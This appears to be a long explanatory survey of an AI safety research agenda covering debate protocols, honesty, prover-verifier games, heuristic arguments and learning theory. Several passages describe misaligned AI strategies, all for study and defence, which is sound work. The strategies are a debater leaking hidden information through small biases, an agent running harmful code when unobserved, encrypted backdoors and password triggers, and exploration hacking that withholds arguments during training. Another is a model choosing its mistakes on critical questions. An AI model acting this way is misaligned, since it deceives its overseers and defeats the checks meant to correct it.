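If the judge's calculation has a million steps, naming one takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. The paper calls this method cross-examination, but unlike in Barnes and Christiano's protocol, Bob doesn't question saved copies of Alice.

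Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors conclude that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits to settle a question of a million bits, however hard the problem is. Twenty is the minimum when every bit of the question matters, because 20 yes-or-no answers can lead the judge to only about a million different places. The number needed may be higher. For example, if the judge's calculation takes n² steps for a question of n bits, their method needs 43 bits, which is still very few. Letting the judge choose at random what to read, and be wrong up to a third of the time, would lower the minimum by at most three bits.

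It would be very hard to prove that debate needs much more than the minimum. A proof that some problem solvable in polynomial time requires log n + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for that problem needs at least 8n logic gates. The best lower bound of this kind that anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n, so such a proof would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

The result is less informative about human effort than the title suggests. The judge in the model is an algorithm that reads three bits of a logical calculation, which is very different from a person deciding whether a summary is fair. The debaters also have unlimited computing power, so the theorem doesn't answer the agenda's question about debaters with limited power. The paper lists both limitations as open problems.

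### Honest or correct?

The debate theorems guarantee correct answers when Alice has a stable argument. But often nobody can be sure of the answer, for instance when the question is whether a new battery will still work in ten years. AISI notes that in such cases the theorems do not restrict what a debate can output.

The agenda therefore asks for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. An honest model would give its best guess, whether or not the guess was right. AISI hopes that a protocol designed only for honesty would need less stability and less computing power.

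It offers what it calls an initial guess at a definition. A model is honest if small circuits can hardly do better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. The circuits are short programs that can query the model or another like it. Suppose a model dates fossils and gets a fifth of them wrong. If you could find the mistakes just by asking the model whether it was sure, the model had information that its answers didn't reflect. If no simple test of this kind works, the mistakes count as honest under this definition.

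The definition seems too strict. Suppose the model dates 100 easy fossils and gets 99 right, then dates 100 hard ones and gets 60 right. A program that flags every hard fossil will catch 40 of the 41 mistakes, even though the model gave its best guess each time. One remedy is to have the model give the probability that each date is right, then test whether the results look like random draws from those probabilities. Bob's estimates in prover-estimator debate already have to pass tests like this.

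None of the four later papers addresses the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves even less room for a best guess, because Alice must answer yes or no to every subclaim.

### Honest answers with a second purpose

Even a good definition of honesty wouldn't cover everything a debater might do. Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, correctly argues that it is, but she chooses evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also picks up an idea that was not part of the question. The Australian government funded the research, in collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

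They study the form of doubly-efficient debate for questions on which people disagree. At each step, Alice estimates the probability of an answer, the protocol draws an answer at random according to her estimate, and Bob can challenge her. Alice also wants to reveal a hidden fact unrelated to the task. She raises every estimate by a tiny amount, Δ, if the fact is true, and lowers every estimate by Δ if it is false. A long series of answers then reveals the fact, though no single answer does.

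If Δ is less than 1/(2,400K), where K is again the conclusion's sensitivity to individual judgements, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within 1.4 percentage points of what it would be with perfectly accurate estimates. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the judge could work out the hidden fact. If K is 1 and Δ is just under this limit, Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 after about six million steps. That is a lot of steps, but arguments that spell out every step can be very long. The result assumes that all the true probabilities lie between 1% and 99%, because Alice can't hide a bias in a step whose answer is certain.

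As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady bias, so a larger W exposes a smaller bias. If K is 1 and W is 10,000, Bob can catch a bias of 1/15,000, about a sixth of the limit without this check. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice with that much bias wins at most once in 150 debates. But the judge has to check many more of Alice's estimates against human answers.

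Holland and colleagues claim only that this check limits the strategy they studied. Alice could easily adapt. If the hidden fact is true, she could raise her estimates on even-numbered steps and lower them on odd-numbered ones, and if it is false, she could do the reverse. Her average error would then be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. To block every such pattern, a protocol would have to make Alice's free choices look random to any feasible test, as Pfau suggested for research advice. The agenda asks about this under unexploitable search, not among its ten questions about debate.

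## What else did it ask of complexity theorists?

In the earlier example, Alice's conclusion was nearly certain because the eleven laboratories' mistakes were independent. The agenda treats independence of evidence as a research problem in its own right. It also includes questions for complexity theorists about proofs that need only one AI system, models whose parts nobody understands, and arguments that fall short of proof but can still be checked by a machine.

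### Independence of evidence

In that example, each result had a 0.9 chance of being sound, so the conclusion had about a 0.9997 chance of being right if the errors were independent. But suppose all eleven laboratories used the same dataset, which has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt. Each result still has a 0.9 chance of being sound, but the results are now either all sound or all wrong, so the conclusion has only a 0.9 chance of being right. Someone who assumed independence would estimate the chance of a wrong conclusion at about one in 3,400, when it is actually one in ten.

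An AI system could produce dozens of arguments that look separate but have the same source. Asking more people to judge them may not help. The AI Security Institute points out that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online note by a self-taught author who asked readers to check it, works out the worst case. If one hidden flaw makes every piece of evidence fail together, a majority vote fails as often as a single piece does, however many pieces Alice adds. Checking the pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because each has the expected error rate.

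This isn't quite the worst case, although the note calls it that. Errors that ruin just over half the pieces can occur almost twice as often without changing the error rate of any single piece. That is why Bob could push the laboratories' conclusion down to 0.82 in the earlier example, not just to 0.9.

Even slight correlation between pieces of evidence limits how reliable a majority vote can be. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, then by the note's method the majority can be wrong up to 0.56% of the time, even with a billion pieces. According to the note, this correlation also makes any amount of evidence worth at most 100 independent pieces. That is too optimistic for a vote, because the majority of 100 independent pieces would be wrong less than once in 10²³ votes.

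Another question in the agenda is what kind of independence a proof needs. In their 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required each piece of evidence to be right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), whatever the other pieces showed. For a question of length 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each piece can be wrong with probability at most 1 in 40,000. They add that a fixed probability such as 2/3 would also be enough if Alice had more evidence. In this example, she could replace each piece with the majority result of about 140 pieces that are each right with probability 2/3.

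This condition is weaker than independence, because the proof only requires a limit on how likely each piece is to fail when others have failed. If a mistake at one laboratory raises the chance of a mistake at another from 2% to 10%, their errors are correlated, but the majority of the eleven laboratories is still at least as reliable as it would be if each erred independently 10% of the time. With the shared dataset, there is no such limit, because one failure makes all the others certain.

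Since the July 2026 correction, this condition no longer makes an argument stable, but it still ensures that the majority is usually right. If Alice wins with evidence that everyone wrongly believes to be independent, the company may get a false answer that has passed the debate. This is worse than an unstable argument, which would leave the company with no answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that nobody can verify independence just by consulting the human judgement oracle. A person can tell you whether each of eleven studies looks sound, but to know whether one corrupt dataset would have made them all fail together, you need to know where the data came from. The note suggests estimating correlations from past debates whose answers later became known, but an adversary could defeat this by building up a good record before exploiting the shared flaw.

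The agenda suggests using debate to decide whether evidence is independent. This should work well when Bob knows about a shared source, because he can name the dataset and a person can check the eleven papers for it. Showing that no shared source exists is much harder. If neither debater knows of one, the judge still can't tell whether the evidence is independent, and evidence about independence might itself share a source.

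The right test may also depend on the subject, so the agenda recommends starting with engineering, mathematics and scientific research. In mathematics, even an enormous number of examples can be weak evidence. One standard formula overestimates the number of primes below x for every x that anyone has tried, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it sometimes underestimates. Trillions of checks succeeded only because all the numbers were too small.

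### Prover-verifier games

An interactive proof can by itself make the verifier almost sure of an answer, which avoids the problem of combining uncertain evidence. In a prover-verifier game, the weak verifier learns by questioning a strong prover it doesn't trust. The agenda calls for work on how to train the prover, what such a game can guarantee, and where it provably fails.

*Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, introduced "self-proving models", which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. Suppose someone asks such a model for the largest number that divides both 1,001 and 273. It answers 91 and adds that 4 × 273 − 1,001 = 91. The verifier doesn't have to search for the answer and only checks that 91 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. The equation implies that any number that divides both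 numbers also divides 91, so none can be larger.

The guarantee has two parts, which Chen and colleagues call standard soundness and relaxed completeness. Soundness covers every question, so a false answer almost never gets past the verifier, whatever the model does. Completeness only requires the model to prove its answers on most questions of the kind it was trained for. If it fails on 5% of them, the user gets no verified answer for that 5%, which is much better than getting false answers. Training can also reward the model whenever the verifier accepts, with little risk of rewarding it for deception.

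However, this works only for problems that already have an interactive proof. Two other papers on the agenda's reading list apply the idea to neural networks more broadly. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues' *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) is about making a model's written reasoning easier to check. That is useful, but a clear argument can still be wrong. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day's *Neural interactive proofs* (2025), which the agenda recommends reading first, is about proving that a model's outputs are correct. If the verifier is a trained network, soundness also depends on what it has learned.

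The Alignment Project also asks theorists to find tasks that people would want an AI to do but for which a prover-verifier system provably can't guarantee safety. In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan answered this for a single prover by proving the limit that led Chen and colleagues to study robust computations.

Security reviews are a practical example, because every answer matters. Suppose an AI system reports that none of the 10,000 functions in a banking program contains a deliberate security hole, and only human experts can recognise one. A single hole would make the claim false, but experts who check 100 functions at random have only a 1% chance of finding it.

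Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by asking several judges each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random human mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. With five experts for each function, there are 50,000 answers, and the AI has to falsify only three of them to hide the hole. That is 0.006%, compared with 0.01% with one expert for each function, so by this measure the extra experts make the review less robust.

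### Small circuits on top of heuristic functions

Some safety tools might help us understand well how a model combines its internal signals, but not how it computes them. Suppose interpretability researchers find that an AI agent runs a piece of code either when the request seems to come from the user and the code looks harmless, or when nobody seems to be watching. The researchers don't know how the model decides whether code looks harmless or whether somebody is watching, because each signal comes from millions of numbers inside the network.

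They can still learn something from the rule. With three yes-or-no signals there are only eight cases to check, and the agent runs harmful code in some of the cases where nobody seems to be watching. Even 20 signals give only about a million cases. But if one of the signals is itself faulty, so that the model classifies certain harmful programs as harmless, checking the rule won't reveal the fault.

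The agenda models this as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. The circuit is a short list of simple operations, and each function is a black box that usually works. The AI Security Institute wants to know which safety tools fit this description and what theorists can prove about them.

The idea has already worked in research on differential privacy, which limits what published statistics reveal about individuals, and on the fairness of algorithms. Suppose a bank predicts that each of 1,000 loan applicants has an 80% chance of repaying, and 800 of them do. The forecast is right on average, but only 120 of the 200 applicants under 25 repay, compared with 680 of the other 800. A test that compares age groups reveals the error, and the bank can correct its forecasts to 60% for the younger group and 85% for the rest.

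The bank can repeat this with other tests until none of them finds a large error. For each correction, the bank adds a small piece of code to the forecasting program to run the test and adjust the forecast. In the age example, the average squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.15. The proof doesn't depend on how the tests work, so a test could be a neural network that nobody understands.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities come from the same kind of construction, with tests built from Alice's strategy. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a method in 2022 for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the size of the resulting circuit grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, but also includes a factor that can be as large as the number of weights in the debaters' network.

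They therefore designed a method that removes this factor, though its circuits grow with the square of the number of outcomes. Ten subclaims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If the network has 100 billion weights, the 2022 method gives a factor of about 10¹⁴ and theirs gives about a million, so Bob is roughly 100 million times smaller, ignoring constants.

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doesn't need this construction, so debate may no longer be the best reason to study small circuits. The agenda's more ambitious uses, such as working out when to trust an interpretability tool, are still open.

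One of its questions concerns encryption, which can make a backdoor (a hidden trigger for different behaviour) very hard to detect. Most encryption needs a large circuit, so it might not fit in the small circuit that calls the heuristic functions. But one of those functions could contain the encryption instead. To get a useful theorem, researchers would have to limit what the functions can do as well as the size of the circuit.

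### Heuristic arguments

Nobody has proved that the digits of π contain infinitely many sevens. But if you treat the digits as independent random draws, you would expect about 100,000 sevens in the first million, and that is roughly how many there are. This is a heuristic argument. It assumes that things are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and a newly discovered pattern can overturn it.

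Many claims about AI systems will probably need arguments of this kind, because full proofs are too hard. The agenda asks whether researchers can express these arguments in a form a computer can check, even if no human can follow them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers include Paul Christiano, has worked on this for several years. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. Eric Neyman of ARC made this principle precise in 2025. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states it for reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output.

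Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- whenever P(C) is true, V(C, π) = 1 for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
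- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V(C, π) = 1 for no such π.

The string π is the reason for the coincidence, and V checks it. The second condition prevents V from accepting everything.

When n = 20, the circuit works on 60 bits, and about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so you would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

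Even very unlikely things can happen by chance if there are enough possibilities. Hilton, also of ARC, gives the example of a one-in-a-hundred event that takes 10 bits to specify. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten of them should occur by chance, and they need no explanation. But there are only about 10⁹¹⁴⁰ ways to build a circuit from 1,000 gates that each act on three of the 60 bits, which is far too few to expect even one with the property P by chance.

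Trying inputs at random wouldn't help V. With n = 100, it would have to try about 10³⁰ inputs to find one whose output ends in 100 zeros, even in an ordinary circuit.

The conjecture lets V be wrong about 1% of circuits because a V that is never wrong probably can't exist. Any logical formula can be turned into a reversible circuit for which P is true exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. If V were never wrong, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that nothing satisfies it. That would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

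But this allowance also weakens the conjecture. Circuits designed for a purpose make up a tiny share of all possible circuits, so V could accept false explanations for every one of them and still meet the second condition. ARC is mainly interested in trained neural networks, which aren't random either. Its researchers have sketched a similar conjecture about networks, in which the coincidence to explain is that a network predicts text far better than a random one would.

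### Is the conjecture true?

Many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC began with a simpler version about counting triangles in random networks of points and lines. That version turned out to be true, but for a reason that revealed little about the general principle.

According to Neyman, the small circuits that ARC generated with the property had an obvious structure that explained it. This experimental evidence is encouraging but weak, because a small circuit has little room for a complicated explanation.

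Neyman argues that someone could refute the conjecture without identifying a particular circuit, by showing that for every V there is some circuit that has the property but that V fails to recognise. This responds to the concern that the conjecture can't be refuted, because any proof that a particular circuit had the property would also give a reason for it.

A slightly weaker version of the conjecture requires V to reject 99% of the random circuits for which P is false. Hilton says the two versions are equivalent if only a tiny share of random reversible circuits satisfy P, which ARC thinks is very likely. Theorists already suspect that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, and ARC needs only a much weaker assumption. If that weaker assumption were wrong, Hilton says, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

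*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the weaker version implies versions with an error rate as low as one likes, such as V rejecting 99.9999% of the circuits instead of 99%. There are about 10⁹¹⁴⁰ circuits in the example above, so an error rate below 1 in 10⁹¹⁴⁰ would mean no errors at all. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of nines, V could reach that rate in polynomial time, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and if they do, any method of lowering the error rate must be slower than this.

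### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The agenda also asks for ways to estimate the probability of very rare events. The usual method is sampling, which means running a system on many inputs and counting how often it fails. If it fails once in a billion runs, you need about 100 billion runs to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. If a failure occurs once in a trillion inputs, a billion training examples have a 99.9% chance of including no input that triggers it, in which case training can't correct it.

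Some averages can be calculated without sampling. Suppose part of a neural network receives a number drawn from a standard bell curve and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would have a typical error of about 0.006.

Wu, Lecomte and four colleagues, all at ARC, extend this to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and applies a simple function to the results. Their algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

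The algorithm describes the distribution of the numbers at each layer and works out how the next layer changes it. It uses quantities called cumulants:

1. The first-order cumulants are the averages.
2. The second-order cumulants measure how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
3. The third-order and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. For a bell curve they are all zero.

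The algorithm tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order and treats almost all higher-order ones as zero. Like the argument about π, this is a heuristic argument because it ignores complicated relationships between the numbers. Tracking higher orders gives a more accurate estimate but takes longer. A layer of 256 numbers has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and nearly 17 million third-order ones, though the fastest version of the algorithm stores the third-order ones in a compressed form.

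Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, the algorithm reaches an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is n times faster, ignoring constants. The proof requires ε to be fairly small and the function at each layer to be a polynomial. They also tested networks with four hidden layers, a width of 256 and the function from the example above, which isn't a polynomial. Their best algorithms beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

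The advantage was larger for rarer events, as the Institute had hoped in its agenda. A developer could also train a network on such estimates, so that training accounts for failures that appear in no sample. Wu and colleagues show that this is possible in a simple case by training one network to imitate another of a different width.

This is real progress on the agenda's question, for which even an algorithm too slow to use would have been an acceptable answer. But language models are very different from the networks in these experiments. The method needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games or simulated physics but not for requests from users. It also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper.

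The biggest gap is that the theorem only covers networks with random weights. It shows that the estimate is good for a typical network of this kind, and ignoring complicated relationships is reasonable when the weights have no pattern. Training creates patterns, and a dangerous failure could depend on the relationships the algorithm ignores. An estimate for a trained network would have to account for these patterns, and the no-coincidence conjecture offers some hope that they have a short description.

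## What did it ask of learning theorists?

The AI Security Institute gave learning theorists eight groups of problems, arranged by the stage at which learning could go wrong. One problem is that the theorems about debate describe debaters at the honest equilibrium, but nobody has proved that training gets them there.

### PAC learning and regret

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner studies a batch of examples and is then tested on new ones. The examples are random draws from a distribution D, and an unknown rule from a known class H labels them. H is PAC learnable if, for every error rate ε and every failure probability δ, some number of examples m is enough for the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from D.

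If H is finite, the learner can pick any rule that fits all the examples, provided that

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule fits them all is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm), and this is no more than δ once m satisfies the formula. With a million rules and 1% for both ε and δ, about 1,850 examples are enough.

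For a neural network made of a billion 16-bit numbers, the formula gives a bound of about 1.1 trillion examples, far more than people could label. Networks learn many tasks from far fewer, and the bound doesn't explain why. It also guarantees nothing if the questions in deployment come from a different distribution than the training examples.

Regret is the usual measure for a learner that is tested at every step. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight. Suppose the best of ten weather forecasters is wrong on 20 days out of 100. If you switch between them and are wrong on 26, your regret is 6. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step tends to zero. The low-stakes bound in the safety case is a limit on regret.

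The standard convergence theorems require a convex loss, so the AI Security Institute's alignment team is hopeful about theories that describe real neural networks more closely, such as singular learning theory.

### Singular learning theory

The agenda begins with training dynamics. Training changes billions of numbers over millions of steps, and the AI Security Institute asks whether a few large-scale quantities could describe the process, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas. Such quantities might show early that a training run is heading towards a deceptive model. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, λ, from a theory by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe.

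Roughly speaking, a model is singular if different settings of its parameters can produce the same behaviour. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), this is true of virtually every neural network. Singularity affects how many settings have a low loss. If a model has two parameters, u and v, and a loss of u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) contrasts this with a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip only 90%.

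In general, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = 1/2. If the data determine all d parameters of a model, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the parameters can vary freely lowers λ.

λ matters because a Bayesian learner, which gives each setting a probability according to how well it fits the data, prefers solutions with a lower λ as well as a lower loss. After n examples, the total probability of the settings around a solution is roughly proportional to

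e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

where L is the loss per example. Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but its λ is lower by 5. After 1,000 examples, the crude solution is tens of billions of times as probable. After about 4,200 the two are level, and after 10,000 the accurate one is overwhelmingly more probable. The learner therefore switches quite suddenly, although nothing about the data has changed. AISI asks whether measurements of λ could predict switches of this kind in a model's honesty.

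The agenda's second group of problems concerns generalisation. An honest model and a deceptive one could behave identically on every training example. *Patterning* (2026) explains that, in that case, λ determines which one a Bayesian learner favours. But nobody has shown that honest models tend to have the lower λ.

Companies also train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian learning. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) presents the extension from Bayesian learning to gradient descent as a claim that researchers argue for, not an established result. Estimates of λ have matched stages of learning in small language models, but the evidence for larger ones is mixed. Ji and colleagues studied how a billion-parameter model learned to match brackets. They compared how steeply the loss rose around each component's weights with how much the model relied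 on that component. Across 154 points in training, changes in the two measures had a median rank correlation of 0.51, though much of this was a trend shared by the whole model.

They tracked ordinary curvature here, not λ. The standard way to estimate λ is to sample weight settings near the trained one. They found that at this scale the samples either moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, or stayed so close to the trained setting that they gave no information about the loss.

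### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. Suppose researchers replace a small share h of the data with legal documents. Let φ be the rise in loss when they disturb the weights of one component and leave the rest alone. They average φ over settings near the trained one, giving each setting w a weight proportional to e^(−nβLₕ(w)), where Lₕ is the loss on the mixed data and β controls how strongly the average favours low loss. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility as

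χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩ is this average. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβ · ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on legal documents minus the loss on the original data. The weights must still add up to 1, which accounts for the remaining term, and the result is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance on the right doesn't involve h, so nobody has to retrain the network. Researchers sample settings near the trained one and record how the two losses vary together.

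Baker and colleagues applied this to single words in a language model with three million parameters. After they subtracted each component's average, a negative value suggested that the component helped predict the word, and a positive value suggested that it hindered the prediction. The pattern of values separated the components that continue repeated phrases from those that predict common word sequences.

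AISI hopes to use this in reverse, to find what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. For instance, a company might want to know which documents make its model flatter users. But a derivative describes only small changes, and the desired change may be large. The method is also at an early stage. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) says the earlier results showed that susceptibilities can reveal structure in "very small language models".

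### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The agenda's third group concerns scalable oversight. Debate is harder to analyse than ordinary training because it has two learners, and each changes the problem the other is learning to solve.

AISI asks whether there is a critical learning rate at which debate training is sure to reach an honest equilibrium. In some simple games, no fixed rate works if both players adjust their choices at the same time in small steps. Suppose Alice picks a number x, Bob picks a number y, and Bob pays Alice xy pounds. At the equilibrium, both pick zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, Alice adds 0.1 × y to her number at each step, while Bob subtracts 0.1 × x from his. Each change is a sensible response to the other player, but together they take the pair about 0.5% further from the equilibrium. After 1,000 steps, the pair is about 145 times as far away as at the start.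 A lower learning rate slows this movement but doesn't reverse it.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers with better methods. Both treat debate as a repeated game with a fixed table of payoffs and give efficient strategies with low regret. If both debaters use such a strategy, their average play approaches an equilibrium. However, both papers assume a subroutine that can search the vast space of arguments. A company would also normally deploy the last version of its model, not an average of all versions.

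Even if training settles down, it may have reached only a local equilibrium. AISI asks whether learning theorists can detect this.

### What an exploration guarantee must show

Let u(A, B) be Alice's average reward when she uses strategy A and Bob uses strategy B. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that, for every alternative A′ or B′,

u(A′, B) ≤ u(A, B) + α and u(A, B′) ≥ u(A, B) − α

so that neither debater is passing up more than α. The required α can be very small, about 0.0001 for a 1% error rate in the earlier example of six levels of majority votes.

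A company can't determine α from the reward during training. If Bob never makes the one reply that would expose a false argument, training can't reinforce that reply, and his reward levels off just as it would at an equilibrium.

This can happen by accident, because some good arguments are hard to stumble on. When a model causes it deliberately, it is called exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that even a well-designed reward wouldn't prevent this. Even if every strategy that earns the maximum reward is safe, the model could be using a different one. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that sufficiently capable language models could fail this way.

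### Four routes to a guarantee

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get such evidence.

A company could train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. When the predicted gain fell to almost nothing, the company would conclude that the debater had tried everything worthwhile. But the predictor would learn from strategies that debaters had already tried, so it would have the least evidence about strategies unlike those.

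The company can avoid this difficulty by comparing the stronger debater with a weaker model it trusts. The trusted model makes many attempts at the same debate, and the company keeps the best. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts wins. A stronger debater that never finds a winning argument after long training would then look suspicious. This comparison sets a minimum for what the stronger debater should achieve, but it can't reveal arguments that the trusted model can't find, and debate is meant for problems where such arguments matter.

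A company might instead look at the weights. If susceptibilities showed that a little extra training data would raise the reward disproportionately, the debater might be holding something back. The heuristic arguments studied by the Alignment Research Center might also help show whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because it explored too little. Neither method works on large trained models yet. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that an exploration guarantee will need new methods that look inside the model.

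The last route is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that counts as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this isn't enough. Suppose Alice always plays rock and Bob always plays paper. More training can't improve Bob's result, so Alice passes the test, although she could win every round by switching to scissors. The test measures only how much more Bob could gain, so a company would also have to freeze Bob and train Alice. Even then, the extra training might fail to find the missing strategy for the same reason the original training did.

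### Eliciting bad contexts

A missing counterargument is one instance of a wider problem. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) imagine a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would behave badly. They ask whether we can find the second context given the first. If we can, a company could find the point in a debate where a withheld argument would change the winner, and train on it.

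If you can recognise bad behaviour, you can easily check a candidate context by running the model on it. Finding such a context is much harder, because a model that reads text in units from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 units. The hope is that the model's weights can guide the search, because they contain whatever makes it behave differently in the second context. The agenda asks whether a trained model holds enough information to construct such a context. It suggests starting with a small circuit that calls heuristic functions, the kind of model it also proposed to complexity theorists.

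A model may sometimes be unable to construct a context in which it would misbehave. For example, it could react to a password that it can recognise but not produce, just as a computer can check your password without storing it. Irving, Bloom and Korbak accept that constructing a context may be harder than knowing that one exists, but they think a method that works in the other cases would remove much of the risk. A commenter raised a related doubt that a model may have no stored list of such contexts and may have to reason its way to a decision each time.

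Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, are a different problem. Another commenter pointed out that enough optimisation of the input can make almost any language model produce almost any output, so a search might always succeed, even with a well-behaved model. A useful definition would have to exclude such inputs, and nobody in the discussion had a complete one. One suggestion was to search only for plausible text. *ContextBench*, a set of tests for methods that rewrite contexts, shows that it is also hard to produce a strong effect with fluent text using current methods.

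### When a model can choose its mistakes

Suppose debate training works and the model is wrong only 1% of the time. It answers 10,000 questions, and a company relies on 100 of those answers to decide whether to release a dangerous system. If the model's 100 mistakes are random, about one of them will be among those 100 answers. But a model that can distinguish the important questions could get all 100 of them wrong and everything else right, and still have the same 1% error rate.

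In general, if a share q of the questions is critical, a model with error rate ε gets a fraction ε of them wrong when its mistakes are random. If it chooses its mistakes, it can get a fraction ε/q wrong, or all of them if ε is larger than q. The AI Security Institute's team notes that learning theory normally treats failures as random. A PAC guarantee can't rule out chosen mistakes, because it limits only the average error over D. The company could test the critical questions separately if it could list them, but a model might notice an opportunity that nobody had thought of.

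The agenda's fourth group of problems, on worst-case behaviour, is about limiting damage. Theorists might find ways to restrict what a model can do when it errs, or prove a limit on the harm that an adversary of a given power could cause. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also asks about letting models decline questions. This could prevent harmful answers, but the company training the model would get no training data on the questions it most needs to learn about. AISI wants a method that limits both regret and the loss of information.

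### Data, hidden rewards and traps

The agenda also covers training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by shaping the data and so, indirectly, the model's internal structure. AISI asks for a "data distribution compiler", which would take a description of the desired behaviour and produce data that trains a model to behave that way. The order of the data might also matter, and ten blocks of text can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

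The sixth group concerns rewards that depend on things nobody observes directly. Suppose an agent manages a nature reserve and sees only camera images. A reserve with 500 animals might produce the same images as one with 50 animals and food in front of every camera. The agent then couldn't tell from the images alone whether people value animals or pictures of animals. AISI asks when the true reward can be recovered from the available data and how many human judgements that would take. Where it can't be recovered exactly, upper and lower limits on it might still be enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

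The same group asks for a regret bound that holds despite traps, which are mistakes nobody can undo. For example, if a door locks for ever after one wrong password and there are 10,000 possible passwords, a learner that guesses will fail 9,999 times in 10,000, and its loss then grows in proportion to time. A useful theorem must therefore assume that the learner has more than trial and error, such as a mentor who can answer questions. AISI also wants the bound to hold when the learner's set of hypotheses doesn't include the truth.

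The last two groups concern models that keep learning after release and networks that come to pursue goals of their own. On the first, AISI wants a limit on how quickly further training can erase a model's safety constraints. On the second, it asks under what conditions a network starts to run an internal search in pursuit of a goal its developers didn't choose.

### Learning from a judge

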